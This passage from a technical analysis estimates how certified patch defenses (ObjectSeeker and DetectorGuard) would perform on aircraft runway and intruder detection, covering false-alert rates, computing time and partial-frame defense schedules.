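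Small objects are also more likely to cause duplicates. With τ at 0.6, at 1 nautical mile, ObjectSeeker still removes a correctly sized runway box that is 31 pixels above or below the base box. For the intruder at 1,000 m, whose box is 6 pixels high, a vertical offset of 3 pixels is enough to leave a duplicate. If τ were raised to 0.8, an offset of 2 pixels would be enough.

The masks may also create false objects. When a mask hides most of an airfield, a short piece of taxiway between the mask's black edge and the grass could look like a runway. The tests on VOC, COCO and KITTI photographs provide little evidence about this, because those datasets have no runway class.

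Another difference is that almost all photographs in these datasets contain a labelled object, while almost all sky tiles contain none. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times on each of 196 tiles, or 23,716 times per frame. Even if only one run in a million produced a false box, a system processing ten frames per second would average about one false box every four seconds. Several of these boxes might mark the same cloud or bird, so there could be fewer separate false intruders.

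### What detectors achieve without a defense

No one appears to have run either defense on runway or intruder images, so only the clean baselines are available. For runways, Bougacha and colleagues reported an AP of 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.812 at 0.75. They pooled these results over all distances and left a breakdown by distance to future work.

The pooled AP of 0.967 still limits how many distant runways the detector could have missed. It means that the detector found at least about 96.7% of all runways at some confidence threshold. The dataset was planned to have the same number of images in each of three distance segments. In the farthest, from 6,000 to 4,500 m, the example runway would measure between 7 by 16 and 9 by 20 pixels. Even if every missed runway was in that segment, the detector found about 90% of the runways there.

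At an IoU of 0.75, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 44%. The true figure is probably higher, because false boxes also lower AP. Tight boxes are still clearly harder at this distance, since moving a 7 by 16 pixel box by one pixel both horizontally and vertically lowers its IoU to 0.67.

The choice of which runways count as correct can change AP more than either defense did on photographs. Bougacha and colleagues trained a second detector to also find runways slightly outside the normal approach conditions. Its AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.870 when only runways within those conditions counted, because its boxes on the additional runways were scored as errors, and 0.967 when the additional runways counted as correct. A test of a certified defense would need to use the same rule before and after adding the defense, or this effect could hide a one-point loss.

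The AVOIDDS intruder detector's recall falls from 98% within 150 m to 82% beyond 500 m. ObjectSeeker would not lower this recall, so any errors it added would be false intruder detections. DetectorGuard can't certify an object the base detector misses, so its certified recall beyond 500 m could be at most 82% with this detector.

### False alerts in flight

At ten frames per second, an alert on 5.2% of images means one false alert every 1.9 seconds on average. At the COCO rate of 2.4%, it means one every 4.2 seconds. The example approach from 3 to 0.3 nautical miles takes about 71 seconds at 70 m/s, so it would produce 37 false alerts at the first rate and 17 at the second. No crew would tolerate either rate. At the 0.2% rate measured on KITTI, the same approach would produce one or two false alerts.

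Some of these alerts might be useful, since a pilot on approach needs to know when the detector has missed the runway. Xiang and Mittal recorded alerts on 4.0% of VOC images with YOLOv4 and 0.9% with the simulated perfect detector. YOLOv4 missed about a fifth of the objects at this setting, so many of its extra alerts were probably about real objects that it had missed.

The system could also wait for several alerts in a row. The table gives the average time until such a run occurs on clean images at ten frames per second, assuming that alerts in different frames are independent.

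| Alerts required in a row | VOC rate (5.2%) | COCO rate (2.4%) | KITTI rate (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 39 seconds | 3 minutes | 7 hours |
| 3 | 12.5 minutes | 2 hours | 145 days |

Independence is a poor assumption for video, because a taxiway that triggers a false alert in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Suppose each false alert has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame, while the overall rate stays at 5.2%. Three alerts in a row would then occur about every 24 seconds instead of every 12.5 minutes. In the worst case, 5.2% of approaches would trigger false alerts in every frame, and waiting for more frames would not help.

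Waiting also weakens the certificate. In each frame where an object is certified, DetectorGuard must either draw a box on part of it or raise an alert. If the system waits for three alerts in a row, an attacker could allow a small box in every third frame and reset the count each time. The system then guarantees only that, in any three successive certified frames, at least one contains a box on the object or the alarm is raised. At ten frames per second, those three frames take up to 0.3 seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 130 m/s get 39 m closer. This weaker guarantee also requires the proof to succeed in three frames in a row.

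Dividing each frame into tiles makes false alerts harder to limit. With 196 tiles per frame and ten frames per second, DetectorGuard could raise a false alert on no more than about one tile in seven million if it is to stay below one per hour. An empty sky is much simpler than a VOC photograph, but only a test on many hours of real flight could show whether that rate is achievable.

### Computing time

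DetectorGuard roughly doubles the computing time. On VOC, YOLOv4 took 54.0 ms per image, the objectness map 48.5 ms, and comparing their outputs 0.2 ms. One graphics processor (GPU) needs about 103 ms per image, so it can process slightly fewer than ten images per second. With two GPUs, the detector and the map can run at the same time, which reduces the total to 54.2 ms. BagNet keeps the map's computing time down by computing its features once for the whole image and reusing them in every window.

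ObjectSeeker needs 4k + 1 detector runs, or 121 at the default k = 30. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the available computing time is less than about 20 times that of the undefended detector, which corresponds to about five lines per axis in ObjectSeeker. With more computing time, ObjectSeeker does much better.

The masked images don't depend on one another, so several GPUs can process them in parallel. With k = 10 and 1,280-pixel images, ObjectSeeker took 770.6 ms per image on one NVIDIA RTX A4000 and 117.4 ms on eight, which is 6.6 times as fast. With eight GPUs and 640-pixel images, it took about 40 ms, or 25 images per second.

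These times are for 41 detector runs. If time increases in proportion to the number of runs, the default k = 30 would take about 2.3 seconds on one GPU, 0.35 seconds on eight, and 0.12 seconds on eight with the smaller images. The smaller images lowered certified recall on VOC by only 0.4 points, but VOC photographs are typically about 500 pixels wide, so the 640-pixel versions lose no detail. Shrinking the example camera's frame to 640 pixels would reduce the runway at 1 nautical mile from 52 by 80 pixels to about 14 by 21.

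Ducoffe and colleagues list low execution time as one of three challenges for vision-based landing. The next table gives ObjectSeeker's estimated load for the aircraft tasks on one GPU, scaled from the measured 770.6 ms by assuming that time is proportional to the number of pixels processed.

| Image and masks | Detector runs per frame | Calculated time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Example crop, k = 30 | 121 | 0.09 seconds |
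| Full frame, k = 30 | 121 | 8.3 seconds |
| Full frame, lines 10 pixels apart | 977 | 67 seconds |
| 196 sky tiles, k = 30 | 23,716 | 18 seconds |
| 196 sky tiles, lines 3 pixels apart | 66,836 | 50 seconds |

The estimates for the crop and the tiles are probably too low, because halving the image width reduced the measured time by a factor of three instead of four. With that scaling, the crop would take almost 0.2 seconds, which is still far more practical than defending the full frame. Removing the overlap between tiles would reduce their number from 196 to 100, but it would cut some intruders in two and still take about nine seconds.

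A detector that skipped the black parts of each image could roughly halve the computation. Each line produces two masked images whose visible parts add up to one full image, so 120 masked images contain as many visible pixels as 60 full images. Xiang and colleagues did not test this.

Protection against two patches would take much more computing time. With 10 lines per axis, combining masks in pairs gives 530 different masked images that are not completely black, and with 30 lines it gives 4,590. Clean AP remained at 94.4% in the small VOC test of this method, so the main drawback is computing time.

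Weight and power matter too. Eight A4000 cards can draw about 1.1 kilowatts, which an airliner could supply but a small drone could not. Newer processors will need less power for the same work, but they would have to be about 180 times as fast as one A4000 to run ObjectSeeker on 196 tiles ten times a second.

### Defending only some frames

The DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker papers both suggest running the defense on a subset of frames. How well this works depends on how long the attack lasts and how much time the aircraft has to react.

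ObjectSeeker seems well suited to defending against a sticker on the window during an approach. With k = 30 on eight GPUs, it would take about 1.3 seconds per full frame, so it could check more than 50 frames between 3 and 0.3 nautical miles, and the sticker would be present in all of them. If the sticker hides the runway just after ObjectSeeker starts processing a frame, the system would have to finish that run and then process a new image. The result would arrive within about 2.5 seconds, during which the aircraft flies about 180 m.

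Between defended frames, the system would use the ordinary detector. If a defended frame contains a runway box that the ordinary detector missed, the system could stop relying on that detector and alert the pilot. For the crop, one GPU may be fast enough to defend at least every second frame.

For an intruder, the delay is much more serious. With 196 tiles, eight GPUs would need about 2.7 seconds per frame. An intruder that becomes visible just after a run begins would not be processed until the next run, so the result could take up to 5.4 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 130 m/s cover about 700 m in that time, so if the intruder first became visible at that distance, the result could arrive at the moment of collision.

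DetectorGuard could defend more frames, but running it on fewer would reduce false alerts. At the VOC rate, running it on one frame in ten would give a false alert every 19 seconds instead of every 1.9 seconds. Frames a second apart also differ more than successive frames do, so requiring two alerts would filter out more false alerts. An intruder would get 130 m closer during the extra second of waiting.

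A fixed schedule would also help an attacker who can change the patch, for example with a screen on another drone. The attacker could show the patch only between defended frames. Choosing the frames at random would make this harder, but not impossible.
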